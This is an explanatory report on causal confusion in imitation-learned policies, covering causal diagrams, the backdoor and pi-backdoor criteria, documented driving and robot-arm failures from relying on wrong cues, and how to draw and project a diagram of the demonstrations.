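# Causal confusion in learned policies: testing which inputs a policy can safely condition on

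## What a cloned policy learns, and the causal terms the tests need

Imitation learning trains a machine to act using recordings of an expert, who may be a human or another machine. These recordings, called demonstrations, pair what the expert observed with the action the expert then took. A learning algorithm uses them to produce a policy, a rule that takes in the current observations and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. The method is attractive when nobody can write down a good score for the machine to maximise, and driving is the usual example. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, note that a precise reward function for driving is hard to design and that experimenting on the road may be unwise, whereas watching good drivers is usually feasible.

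The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the expert's action from the inputs, much as it would be trained to label photographs. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace the idea back to Widrow and Smith (1964). (The main alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal, then trains a policy to maximise it.) The cloned policy estimates P(action | inputs), the probability that the expert takes an action given that the recorded inputs have certain values.

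That probability describes the expert's data, and problems start when the policy acts in the expert's place. Whatever influenced the expert can then affect the policy's actions only through the inputs the policy receives. The policy's actions also affect its own later inputs, so the mix of situations it encounters soon differs from the mix in the demonstrations. This difference is called covariate shift.

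De Haan and colleagues illustrate the danger with two driving policies trained on the same demonstrations with the same network design. Policy A receives a camera image of the windscreen and the dashboard, while policy B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake. Because braking usually lasts longer than an instant, the driver is nearly always braking when the light is on in the recordings, and policy A learns to brake only when it sees the light. Both policies fit the demonstrations well. On the road, policy B brakes for pedestrians but policy A does not, because the light comes on only after the brake is pressed and the expert is no longer there to press it.

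The story is a thought experiment; measured cases follow in the next section. Policy A had more information and drove worse. Testing it on examples held back from training, the usual safeguard in machine learning, would not have revealed the problem, because the light accompanies braking in those examples too. The dashboard light is a nuisance variable, meaning that it correlates with the expert's action without influencing it. A policy suffers from causal confusion when it relies on such an input and therefore fails once it acts for itself. De Haan and colleagues mostly call this "causal misidentification", but later authors adopted "causal confusion" from the title of their paper.

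### One small diagram

Much of the formalism for defining exactly when an input is a cause comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is built on the structural causal model. In the definition Bareinboim and colleagues use, this model has four parts: the variables of interest, a set of hidden background variables, a function for each variable of interest that computes its value from some of the others and some of the background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. All randomness comes from the background variables, so their values determine all the others.

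We rarely know the functions in a real case, so a causal diagram leaves them out and shows only how the variables may be connected. It has an arrow from each variable to those it may directly influence, and a two-headed arrow between two variables that may share a hidden cause, called a hidden confounder. The diagram's main assumptions are in the missing arrows, which rule out a direct influence or a hidden confounder.

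Here is a diagram for the braking story, with two details added.

```
W → B → L      pedestrian in the road → braking a moment ago → dashboard light
W → X → Y      pedestrian in the road → braking now → outcome
W → Y          pedestrian in the road → outcome
X ↔ C ↔ Y      C: the car's rain-sensing wipers are running
```

The outcome Y is whether the car gets through the scene without hitting anybody or skidding. Two hidden events can start the wipers: a splash from a passing lorry, which also makes the driver brake, and drizzle, which also makes the road slippery but does not change how this driver brakes. The recordings contain neither event, so each appears as a two-headed arrow. Real driving would need more arrows, for example because braking affects the car's speed a moment later.

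A path is any sequence of linked variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable in the middle of a path has one of three roles. B is the middle of a chain in W → B → L. W is a fork in B ← W → X, because both arrows point away from it. C is a collider in X ↔ C ↔ Y, because both arrows have an arrowhead at C.

Chains and forks transmit association unless we condition on the middle variable, that is, look only at cases where it has a given value. Suppose a pedestrian is in the road in half of the recorded moments, and the expert brakes 90% of the time when there is a pedestrian and 10% of the time when there is none, independently at each moment. Then the expert is braking now with probability 0.82 if the dashboard light is on and 0.18 if it is off. The light predicts braking well, but only through the path L ← B ← W → X. Among the moments with a pedestrian, the expert brakes 90% of the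 time whether the light is on or off, because conditioning on W blocks the path.

An intervention, written do(.), sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes, which is different from observing the variable's value. If a mechanic wires the dashboard light permanently on, the expert still brakes in half of all moments, so P(X = brake | do(L = on)) is 0.5, whereas P(X = brake | L = on) was 0.82. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with an espresso machine, where a working barometer is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but forcing its needle to zero does not change the pressure.

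An intervention can also replace the rule that sets a variable. Under do(π), the policy π replaces the expert's function for choosing X, and every other function in the model stays the same. Running a cloned policy is an intervention of this kind. Behavioural cloning estimates probabilities from observation but uses them under intervention, and the training procedure doesn't check that the observational and interventional probabilities agree.

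### Opening a collider

A collider, by contrast, blocks a path by default, and conditioning on it opens the path. Ignoring the pedestrian, suppose that splash and drizzle each occur in half of the recorded moments, independently of each other, and that the wipers run whenever at least one of them occurs. Among the moments when the wipers are running, drizzle is certain if there was no splash, but has a probability of one half if there was. Conditioning on the wipers, their common effect, has made the two independent events dependent. Since a splash makes the driver brake, braking has also become evidence about how slippery the road is. Conditioning on a descendant of a collider, a variable further down the arrows from it, can have the same effect.

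The general rule is d-separation. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on that path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor any of its descendants. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set in every model that fits the diagram. If the set does not d-separate them, Bareinboim and colleagues state only that they are dependent given that set in at least one model that fits the diagram, which may not be the true one.

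With this rule in hand one can state Pearl's backdoor criterion, the ordinary test for whether a set of recorded variables is enough to work out the effect of X on Y. A backdoor path is a path between X and Y that begins with an arrowhead pointing into X. The diagram has two, X ← W → Y and X ↔ C ↔ Y. A set S satisfies the criterion if it contains no descendant of X and blocks every backdoor path. Then

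P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, s) P(s), summing over the values s of S,

and the right-hand side contains nothing but ordinary frequencies. In the diagram, {W} passes. The empty set fails, because it leaves the path through the pedestrian open. {W, C} fails too, although it contains more: adding the wipers opens a path that had been closed. (The set {W, L} passes, which turns out to be less reassuring than it sounds, for reasons that a later section goes into.)

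### What "safe to condition on" will mean

Pearl's criterion answers a question about effects, and its formula needs data on Y. Someone who clones a driver usually has no such data. The demonstrations contain what the driver saw and did, and no column for how well it went. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, therefore ask for something else. They want a policy π, computable from the demonstrations, for which

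P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model that fits the diagram. On the left is the distribution of outcomes when the learner acts, and on the right the distribution when the expert acted. If such a policy exists, the expert's performance is imitable. A conditioning set, meaning the inputs that a policy is allowed to use, is safe in this report's sense if cloning the expert on those inputs makes the two sides equal.

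It may seem odd to promise that two distributions match when nobody has measured either. Zhang and colleagues in fact prove that with Y unrecorded, the demonstrations and the diagram can never settle the left-hand side for policies in general. Equality is an easier target. Take a policy that conditions on the pedestrian alone. Because {W} blocks both backdoor paths,

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(w) π(x | w) P(y | x, w), summing over w and x.

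The last factor is unknown. But if π(x | w) matches the expert's P(x | w), the sum equals the expert's P(y) whatever that factor is, so the learner gets the same distribution of results as the expert even if no one knows what those results were.

The argument no longer holds once the wipers are among the inputs. If, in the moments without a pedestrian, the expert brakes exactly when there is a splash and the car skids exactly when it brakes on drizzle, then the expert skids in a quarter of these moments. A clone that ignores the wipers brakes at random half of the time and also skids in a quarter of them. A clone that conditions on the wipers never brakes when they are off and brakes two times in three when they are running. The wipers run in three quarters of the moments, and drizzle is present in two thirds of those, so this clone skids in ¾ × ⅔ × ⅔, or a third, of all the moments. The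 best guess from the wipers is right about the expert's action three times in four, against one in two without them, so choosing by prediction accuracy would select the clone that skids more often.

So "safe" refers to outcomes. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) observes that the more usual aim of imitation is to resemble the expert's behaviour, and that matching the expert's return may require quite different behaviour when the learner and expert have different observations. Safety is also defined relative to the expert, so if the expert drives badly, a policy with a safe conditioning set will drive just as badly. For a single decision, Zhang and colleagues derive a test called the π-backdoor criterion, which adapts Pearl's backdoor criterion.

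### Two problems under one name

"Causal confusion" refers to two different failures, and it is easy to assume that a remedy for one also fixes the other.

In the first, the expert used something that the recordings lack. Zhang and colleagues imagine a learner that studies motorway traffic from drone footage. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars, which the example compresses into a single variable Z. It does not show the tail light T of the car in front (a different light from the one on the dashboard), which the human driver watches and which also bears on how good the driver's action is. Every variable is 0 or 1, and ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two terms differ. Z and a hidden variable U are fair coin tosses, and the rest follows:

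- T = Z ⊕ U
- X = Z ⊕ (not T)
- Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ T

Substituting the driver's rule for X into the last line gives Y = 1 every time, so the expert is perfect. Substituting the first line into the second shows that X is always the opposite of U. The driver's action is the only trace of U in the footage, so the driver seems to accelerate half of the time whatever Z is. A clone that learns P(x | z) without any error will therefore accelerate at random half of the time, and its expected reward is 0.5 against the expert's 1. Bareinboim and colleagues simplify the example further by rewarding the driver for doing the opposite of a hidden signal, and the clone again earns half of what the expert earns. More footage would not help, because the clone already has the probabilities exactly right and the fault lies in the conditioning set.

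In the second failure, the inputs include every direct cause of the expert's action. Policy A's camera captured the pedestrian as well as the dashboard. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that cloning reaches the expert's performance in this case if there is also no hidden confounding, but their theorem applies to a policy that copies P(action | inputs) exactly. A trained network only approximates that distribution, and it can score very well on the demonstrations while relying on a nuisance variable, as Policy A did with the dashboard light.

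Zhang and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote, which separates their problem from work in which the expert's input is fully observed, such as that of de Haan and colleagues. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) also lists causal confusion and unobserved confounders separately, alongside sensor shift and temporally correlated noise. Other writing uses the term "causal confusion" less carefully, even though the two failures need different checks.

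## Documented cases of policies that relied on the wrong cue

Researchers have trained real policies that failed in much the same way as the imaginary car with the visible dashboard. In the first three cases below, the misleading input carried information about what the expert had just done, so once the policy was in control, its own behaviour began to determine that input. In the last two, the misleading input was a background or camera position that happened to accompany one motion in the demonstrations. The evidence also varies, because some experimenters added or moved the suspected cue and saw the behaviour change, while others saw a policy do badly and inferred a likely reason.

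### The previous action as an extra input

De Haan and colleagues added the misleading input themselves, so they knew exactly what it was. They used five standard control tasks: MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to improve a policy's reward, and recorded its behavior. They then trained two networks of the same design to imitate the expert from the same recordings.

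One clone received the usual observations, and the other also received the previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, the previous action was added to the state vector, and the first clone received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a white digit in the lower left corner of the image.

All the clones predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error. A clone given the usual observations approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, but a clone also given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the clone given the previous action as a digit had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than the clone without it, but scored lower in the game.

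Suppose an expert repeats its previous action on 95% of steps. A policy that always outputs the previous action is then right 95% of the time on recordings, and it scores higher than a policy that watches the ball and picks the expert's action 93% of the time. But when the first policy runs on its own, it repeats its opening action forever. The steps on which the expert changed its action contain most of what there was to learn, but they make up only 5% of the steps used to compute average accuracy.

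Looking for correlations in the recordings would not have exposed the previous action as the wrong cue either. For MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how many bits of information each input gives about the expert's action. The previous action gave 0.654 bits, which is more than one of the two inputs that influence the expert's action (0.377) and less than the other (0.707).

They then measured the same thing with the previous state and action held fixed, which is roughly how standard algorithms try to discover causes in recorded data. All three values fell below 0.03 bits, as if nothing in the input influenced the expert at all. The trouble is that the car's present state follows exactly from its previous state and action, so fixing those leaves nothing to vary. (The largest of the three leftovers belonged to the previous action itself. That can only be estimation error, since the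 previous action was one of the things held fixed.)

Because the two clones differed in a single input, this experiment shows that the previous action caused the loss of reward. The training method also matters. On Hopper, de Haan and colleagues gave the same extra input to generative adversarial imitation learning, a method that lets the learner act in the environment and adjusts it until its behaviour resembles the expert's. The learner's reward curves with and without the previous action did not differ significantly, although it needed about 1,500 episodes of practice.

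### A driving policy with a memory

Experiments with planted cues cannot show how often causal confusion arises by itself, so de Haan and colleagues also reprint results from a driving experiment in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Dequan Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues trained policies to imitate a driver in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, whose streets look nearly photographic. The demonstrations included deliberate disturbances, a common way to show a learner how to recover from mistakes. Two policies with the same network design received an overhead view of the scene, and one also received the car's recent positions.

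| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Lower perplexity means a policy predicts the recorded actions better. Perplexity over discrete actions cannot be below 1, so these figures are presumably on another scale, but only their order matters here. The policy with the history predicted the driver's actions better than the policy without it, but when driving, it covered only a little over half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

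De Haan and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. They attribute the confusion to the history of positions, which reveals the driver's previous actions and lets the policy copy them. They add that two other driving projects, from 2006 and 2019, also found that including a history made the cloned policy worse.

The table shows that having a history was associated with worse driving. Copying past actions is a plausible explanation, and ordinary overfitting is a poor alternative, because an overfitted policy should have done worse on the held-out demonstrations. But nobody removed the information about past actions while leaving the rest of the history in place. The policy may instead have made a few small errors, ended up with a recent path unlike any in the recordings, and responded erratically without copying anything. The collision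 figures also vary widely.

### The car that stays stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a more specific failure in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They recorded an automatic driver that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, then trained a policy to imitate it from a single camera image, the car's speed, and a command such as to turn left at the next junction.

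In recorded driving, a car stopped at a red light is almost always still stopped a moment later, so low speed predicts that the throttle won't be used. A policy that relies on this correlation stops at the light and has difficulty starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

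Training on more demonstrations increased the share of episodes that ended in an inertia failure. Codevilla and colleagues plot that share without listing the values, but they list the percentage of episodes that timed out, which should include cars that stalled as well as cars that were only slow. These are the results on roads without traffic for policies trained on 10 and 100 hours of driving.

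| Test condition | Timeouts, 10 h | Timeouts, 100 h | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 1.3% | 2.3% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| New weather | 1.3% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| New town | 12.7% | 7.7% | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| New town and new weather | 4.0% | 42.0% | 90.7% | 55.3% |

The jump in timeouts from 4% to 42% appears only when both the town and the weather are new. In a new town with familiar weather, timeouts fell. With moderate traffic in the new town and new weather, they rose from 6% to 28%. Red-light violations also rose, from 64% to 78% on the empty roads of the new town in new weather, so the extra data had not made the policy more cautious about waiting at lights.

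All of the recordings came from one town, which may explain why training on ten times as much driving made the policy worse. Codevilla and colleagues argue that a dataset's variety can grow more slowly than its most common behaviours, so extra hours mainly reinforce what the policy already does too readily. Chance may account for some of the increase in failures, because policies that differed only in their random training seed varied a good deal. Of two such policies, one ended more episodes in collisions with vehicles and the other timed out more often. But inertia failures also became more frequent with more data in a separate comparison that averaged four training runs for each amount.

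The role of speed is an inference here too, because nobody fed the policy a false speed to see whether it would stop or start. The closest thing to an experiment was an attempted remedy, in which Codevilla and colleagues made the part of the network that processes the image also predict the car's speed. This was meant to encourage the network to use visual cues such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light. In the new town and new weather, it raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still stalled.

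Speed is also a harder case than the dashboard light, because the automatic driver's actions really did depend on it. The driver aimed for 35 km/h on straight roads and used a feedback controller, which sets the throttle according to the gap between actual and desired speed. Codevilla and colleagues point out that a policy without the speed cannot learn when to accelerate or brake. Deleting the input would therefore remove something the policy needs. The clone's mistake was to remain stopped because it had already stopped, when the automatic driver had remained stopped because of the traffic light.

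The problem had shrunk by 2023 but had not gone away. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a policy whose first stage explicitly learns to predict whether the car should move. Under the same eight-second rule, it still had a few inertia failures at traffic lights. Other vehicles often helped, since their movements could prompt a stalled car to set off again. This fits the smaller rise in timeouts that Codevilla and colleagues saw in traffic. These results from 2019 and 2023 do not establish whether the end-to-end driving systems of 2026 stall in the same way.

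### A white background and a falling book

The wrong cue can be unrelated to the past. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot arm that has to take a particular book off a shelf. The arm can pull the book out horizontally if it is on its own, but has to pull it out vertically if another book is stacked on top, so that the upper book stays on the shelf. The arm was controlled by a diffusion policy, which starts with random movements and refines them step by step into usable ones, using colour images from one camera. The dataset held 120 demonstrations.

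| | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Book with another on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

Each motion appears 60 times. The horizontal pull appears in three-quarters of the demonstrations with a white background and in none of those with a dark background. A policy that used only the background would choose the right motion in 100 of the 120 demonstrations, but the books were also clearly visible, and a policy that used them would be right in all 120.

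The experimenters kept the background white and varied the number and position of irrelevant books nearby. The arm succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44%). It often pulled horizontally even though another book lay on top, causing that book to fall. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, attributes this to the white background.

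The remedy was to filter the demonstrations with a method called Cupid. Cupid first runs the trained policy 25 times and scores each run +1 for a success or −1 for a failure. It then uses the network's gradients to estimate how giving each demonstration more weight in training would have changed the probability of the actions in those runs. A demonstration ranks low if extra weight on it would favour the actions of failed runs over those of successful ones. After Cupid removed half of the demonstrations, many of them horizontal pulls against white, a newly trained policy succeeded in 84% of 25 attempts.

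The improvement from 11 successes to 21 is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't clearly show that the policy had relied on the background. Removing horizontal pulls against white weakens the link between the background and the motion, but it also makes horizontal pulls rarer overall. That alone could have led the policy to favour the vertical pull on any background and so drop fewer books. Agia's explanation is probably right, because the two motions were equally common before the removal and the policy still favoured the wrong one. Changing the background during testing would separate the two explanations, but the experimenters kept it white throughout.

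The same test shows how a diagnosis can go wrong. A rival method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to tell the situations in failed runs from those in successful runs. Most failures involved a stacked book, and the classifier appeared to treat the book as their cause, which is the same kind of mistake the policy had made. *CUPID* points out that filtering the demonstrations on that basis would remove examples of the vertical pull and strengthen the misleading correlation.

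### Camera position in place of the instruction

The bookshelf policy learned from 120 demonstrations. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, have usually trained on far more data before anyone adapts them to a task. *CUPID* adapted one of these models, π0 from Physical Intelligence, to two of its other tasks using unfiltered demonstrations, and the model could not complete them reliably. The paper concludes that pre-training does not by itself teach a model to disregard poor or fragile strategies in the data it sees later. However, neither task was about a misleading background.

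In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) adapted π0 to a real robot using two sets of demonstrations. One set paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When they then tested the robot with viewpoint A and instruction D, it carried out C, which showed that it was following the camera viewpoint rather than the instruction.

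In this case, someone did move the cue. π0's new demonstrations gave no way to tell whether the viewpoint or the instruction mattered, because the two always changed together. A person would still follow the instruction, knowing what instructions are for. Either pre-training had not given π0 a preference for the instruction, or the later training overrode it.

Xing and colleagues saw something similar in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many separate projects. In a simulator, they told each policy to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke, a task that occurs only in another part. Xing and colleagues think the policies relied on visual cues over the text instruction. This is weaker evidence than the π0 test because several aspects of a scene can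 reveal which project it resembles.

Their explanation starts from how people assemble such collections. Each project films its own tasks in its own laboratory, so the look of the room reveals which project a recording came from, and the project in turn reveals the likely task. Let u stand for what should determine the action, such as the instruction, and v for what should not, such as the viewpoint. Suppose two datasets of equal size have no values of u or v in common, and that u and v are independent within each of them. Then Xing and colleagues show that

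Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4).

Ī is the mutual information between u and v, scaled to run from 0 to 1. C measures the variety inside the datasets and is the sum of four entropies in bits, one for u and one for v in each dataset. Either variable identifies the dataset, which gives exactly one bit of information. The scaling divides that one bit by the average entropy of u and v over the whole collection, which is 1 + C/4.

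In the π0 test, each dataset had one viewpoint and one instruction, so C was 0 and the correlation was perfect. If each dataset had four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely instructions, C would be 8 and Ī would drop to a third. But the viewpoint would still identify the dataset with certainty and rule out half of the instructions. Removing this link requires overlap, with the same viewpoints and instructions appearing in both datasets. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on Ī that falls to zero as the overlap becomes complete.

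In controlled simulations, policies were trained with one range of viewpoints always paired with one set of object positions and a second range with a second set, then tested on the opposite pairings. Lack of variety within the datasets and lack of overlap between them both contributed to the policies' reliance on viewpoint.

Xing and colleagues call the fault shortcut learning. Unlike the previous action in Pong, camera position does not depend on what the policy does, so a policy that relies on it can work well as long as the old pairings hold. It fails when someone moves the camera or asks for a different task. On this evidence, robot policies still had the fault in 2025, including at least one with extensive pre-training.

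### Symptoms to look for

A low held-out loss rules out none of this, so the useful signs come mostly from running the policy.

- An extra input lowers the held-out loss and makes the policy perform worse. The fair comparison trains two policies that differ only in that input, with random noise in its place for the second one. It needs several training runs of each, because Codevilla and colleagues found that the random seed alone could change success rates by up to 42% on roads with traffic.

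- More demonstrations of the same kind make the policy worse in unfamiliar conditions. This suggests that the additional recordings are strengthening a correlation that holds only where people made them. A test in the training town would have missed it in the inertia case, and so would a test that changed the weather alone.

- The policy repeats its actions more than the expert did, or stays still once it has stopped. One can look for this before deployment by computing the prediction accuracy separately for the steps on which the expert changed its action. A policy that copies will be accurate everywhere else and poor on those. During test runs, the eight-second rule gives a simple count of stalls, though someone still has to check that the road was clear.

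- The behaviour changes when someone moves one feature and leaves the task alone. This is the most direct test of the four, and a table of the demonstrations shows where to apply it. Any combination of feature and task that the table lacks is worth trying. For the bookshelf that means a lone book against a dark background, which none of the 120 demonstrations contains.

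## Drawing the causal diagram of the demonstrations

All four of those checks need a trained policy. With a causal diagram, a designer can check whether an input is safe to use before training, though the result is only as reliable as the diagram. Bareinboim and colleagues list three sources for a diagram: a template for the type of problem, knowledge of the particular case, and an algorithm that infers the diagram from data. For demonstrations, most of the diagram has to come from knowledge of the case, because the recordings leave much of the causal structure undetermined.

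### From a list of sensors to a diagram

In this invented example, an operator uses a joystick to control a robot arm, which pushes small parts across a table into one of two bins. Each part takes two pushes. The operator can see the whole room, including which bin is full. The learner will have only a camera on the arm's wrist, which shows the part and, in one corner, a status light for the direction of the last push. A compressor sometimes makes the table vibrate. This shifts the part slightly and jogs the joystick, which stands on the same table.

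The first step is to list everything that might matter and ask who has access to it.

| Variable | Did the operator perceive it? | Is it in the recordings? | Will the learner have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: position of the part | yes | yes | yes |
| X: push command | yes | yes | yes, its own |
| L: status light | in view, but ignored | yes | yes |
| C: which bin is full | yes | no | no |
| V: vibration | no | no | no |
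| M: current in the arm's motor | no | no | no |
| Y: part lands in a bin with room | yes, afterwards | no | no |

Whether a variable is hidden therefore depends on the agent, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out, and the full bin is an example. The last column needs a separate check because a laboratory may record with equipment that the finished robot lacks, such as a ceiling camera. A variable that only such equipment records belongs in the diagram but not in the conditioning set. It also helps to split the camera image into separate nodes. The network receives the image as one input, but the part and the light have different causes, which a single "image" node would conceal.

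The next step is to put the variables in time order. C comes first, followed by P1, X1, then L2 and P2, then X2, where the numbers refer to the two pushes. Arrows cannot point backwards in time, so any arrow between variables at different times has only one possible direction. The outcome Y goes last. Nobody recorded Y, but the diagram must show what influences it because safety is a claim about Y.

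The designer next draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one wherever changing the earlier one, with everything else held fixed, might change the later one. If two variables are suspected of sharing a cause that nobody can name, the designer draws a two-headed arrow between them. If the designer can name the cause, it is better to draw it as a variable for now, since that makes it easier to notice everything it affects.

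The designer then repeats the arrows for one push at each time step. Of the hidden variables, C is a single node for both pushes, because the same bin stays full. V gets a new node for each push, on the assumption that a burst of vibration ends before the next push begins.

```
P1 → X1    P2 → X2              the operator watches the part
P1 → P2    X1 → P2              a push moves the part
X1 → M → L2                     the motor current switches the light
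P2 → Y     X2 → Y               the last push decides where the part lands
C → X1     C → X2     C → Y     the full bin
V1 → P1    V1 → X1              vibration at the first push
V2 → P2    V2 → X2              vibration at the second push
```

A designer who suspects hidden influences but cannot locate them could start from a template instead. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives one in which the action, the reward and the next state may all depend on the same hidden variable. For the arm, this template would be more cautious than necessary because it allows the vibration to affect the outcome directly.

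### Removing the hidden variables

The graphical tests work on a diagram without C, V and M. Latent projection removes them and leaves a trace of each. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) gives it as three rules for removing one hidden variable u:

- where a ← u → b, add a ↔ b
- where a ↔ u → b, add a ↔ b
- where a → u → b, add a → b

Then delete u and go on to the next hidden variable. For the arm, removing M turns X1 → M → L2 into X1 → L2. Removing V1 and V2 gives P1 ↔ X1 and P2 ↔ X2. C points to three variables, so it leaves a two-headed arrow for each of the three pairs. Y stays, although it is unrecorded, because the tests are about Y. This is the finished diagram:

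```
P1 → X1    P1 → P2    X1 → P2    P2 → X2
X1 → L2    P2 → Y     X2 → Y
P1 ↔ X1    P2 ↔ X2                        vibration
X1 ↔ X2    X1 ↔ Y     X2 ↔ Y              full bin
```

The second rule would apply if the vibration lasted from one push to the next. The drawing would then include V1 → V2, and the projection would add P1 ↔ P2, P1 ↔ X2 and X1 ↔ P2.

Two variables can have both kinds of arrow between them, as P1 and X1 do, because the operator watches the part and the vibration disturbs both the part and the command.

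The tests can use the shorter diagram, called the projection, in place of the original. *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (Richardson, Evans and colleagues, 2017) proves that a set of remaining variables d-separates two others in the projection exactly when it does so in the original.

### Context the expert knew, and noise

The full bin and the vibration both become two-headed arrows, but a learner should treat them in opposite ways. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) divides hidden variables into context, which the expert knew and acted on, and noise, which was hidden from the expert too and disturbs both the situation and the action. In its airline pricing example, seasons and events are context because the people who set the profit margin know about them, although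 the data omit them. Fluctuating operating costs are noise because they also enter the final price, but those people do not know them when they set the margin.

They assume that noise adds to the action:

recorded action = expert's choice, given the state and the context + noise

The learner should reproduce the first term, or its best estimate of it, because the operator succeeds by steering parts away from the full bin and a policy that loses this effect will do worse. It should not reproduce the second term, which is noise the operator didn't choose. In the framework of Shao and colleagues, noise also continues to disturb actions after deployment, so a learner that reproduced it would add more noise to what is already there.

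Behavioural cloning does not separate the two terms. It learns the average recorded action for given inputs, and those inputs depend partly on the noise. Suppose the part lies p to the right of the gripper, and the operator always means to move right by exactly p. A jolt of size v moves the part to the right by v and throws the joystick to the left by 2v, so the recorded command is p − 2v. Suppose also that the part's offset before the jolt is independent of the jolt, and that both have the same distribution, centred on zero. Then among all the moments with offset p, the average jolt is p/2, and the average recorded command is p − 2 × p/2 = 0. The clone therefore learns not to correct any offset.

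The projected diagram does not distinguish context from noise, so it helps to label each two-headed arrow as one or the other before deleting the hidden variable. The variables it affects give some indication of which it is. In the framework of Shao and colleagues, noise affects states and actions but not the reward directly, whereas context can affect the reward too. One physical cause can also be both. If the operator feels the table shaking and pushes more gently, that part of the vibration's influence is context, and only the involuntary jolt is noise.

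### What a wrong arrow does

When in doubt, it is safer to draw the arrow. An arrow means only that an influence is possible, so adding one never rules out a model that the diagram already allowed. For a fixed conditioning set, an extra arrow leaves every open path open and may create new open paths. A set that failed the test before will therefore still fail, though one that passed may now fail.

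A missing arrow can cause the opposite error. Suppose the arm's designer forgets about the bins and leaves out the arrows X1 ↔ X2, X1 ↔ Y and X2 ↔ Y. The part's position then blocks every backdoor path in the diagram between the second push and the outcome. But if each bin is equally likely to be the full one, and the position is unrelated to which one is full, a clone that uses only the position will send half of the parts to the full bin, while the operator sends none there. A reversed arrow combines a missing arrow with an extra one, so it can cause either error.

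Too much caution makes the diagram useless, because no conditioning set will pass if every pair of variables has both kinds of arrow that time order allows.

Shao and colleagues measured how much omitting two-headed arrows between time steps reduces a learned policy's reward. Their method for removing noise, which a later section explains, requires the noise horizon k, the number of steps after which the noise is independent of its earlier value. Assuming too small a k amounts to omitting some of these arrows. They set the true horizon to 10 and gave the method smaller values in a toy ticket-pricing task and in Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Rewards are scaled so that 1 matches the expert without noise and 0 matches a random policy.

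| Assumed horizon | Half Cheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Small omissions did little harm to the running robot's performance, but its reward halved when the assumed horizon dropped from 6 to 5. The results varied a good deal, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.20 at those two values. Performance on the pricing task declined more steadily. Too large a k leaves the method valid but gives it weaker evidence to learn from, and the same asymmetry holds for arrows in general.

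### What the recordings can check

A diagram implies that certain variables are independent given others, and if all of them are recorded, the data can contradict it. In the arm's diagram, X1 d-separates the status light from both positions and from the second push. If the light has a loose contact and fails at random one time in ten, then among recordings in which the first push went left, the second push should go left equally often whether or not the light came on. If the frequencies differ by more than chance would explain, the diagram is wrong, perhaps because the operator does glance at the light.

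Without the loose contact, the first push would fully determine the light's state, so there would be nothing to test, as with the measurements on MountainCar.

These are the only independences that the arm's diagram implies among the recorded variables. The diagram has no arrow from P1 to X2, because the operator is supposed to look only at where the part is now, but no independence test can check this assumption. A test would have to condition on P2 to block P1 → P2 → X2, but P2 is a collider on P1 → P2 ↔ X2, so conditioning on it opens that path.

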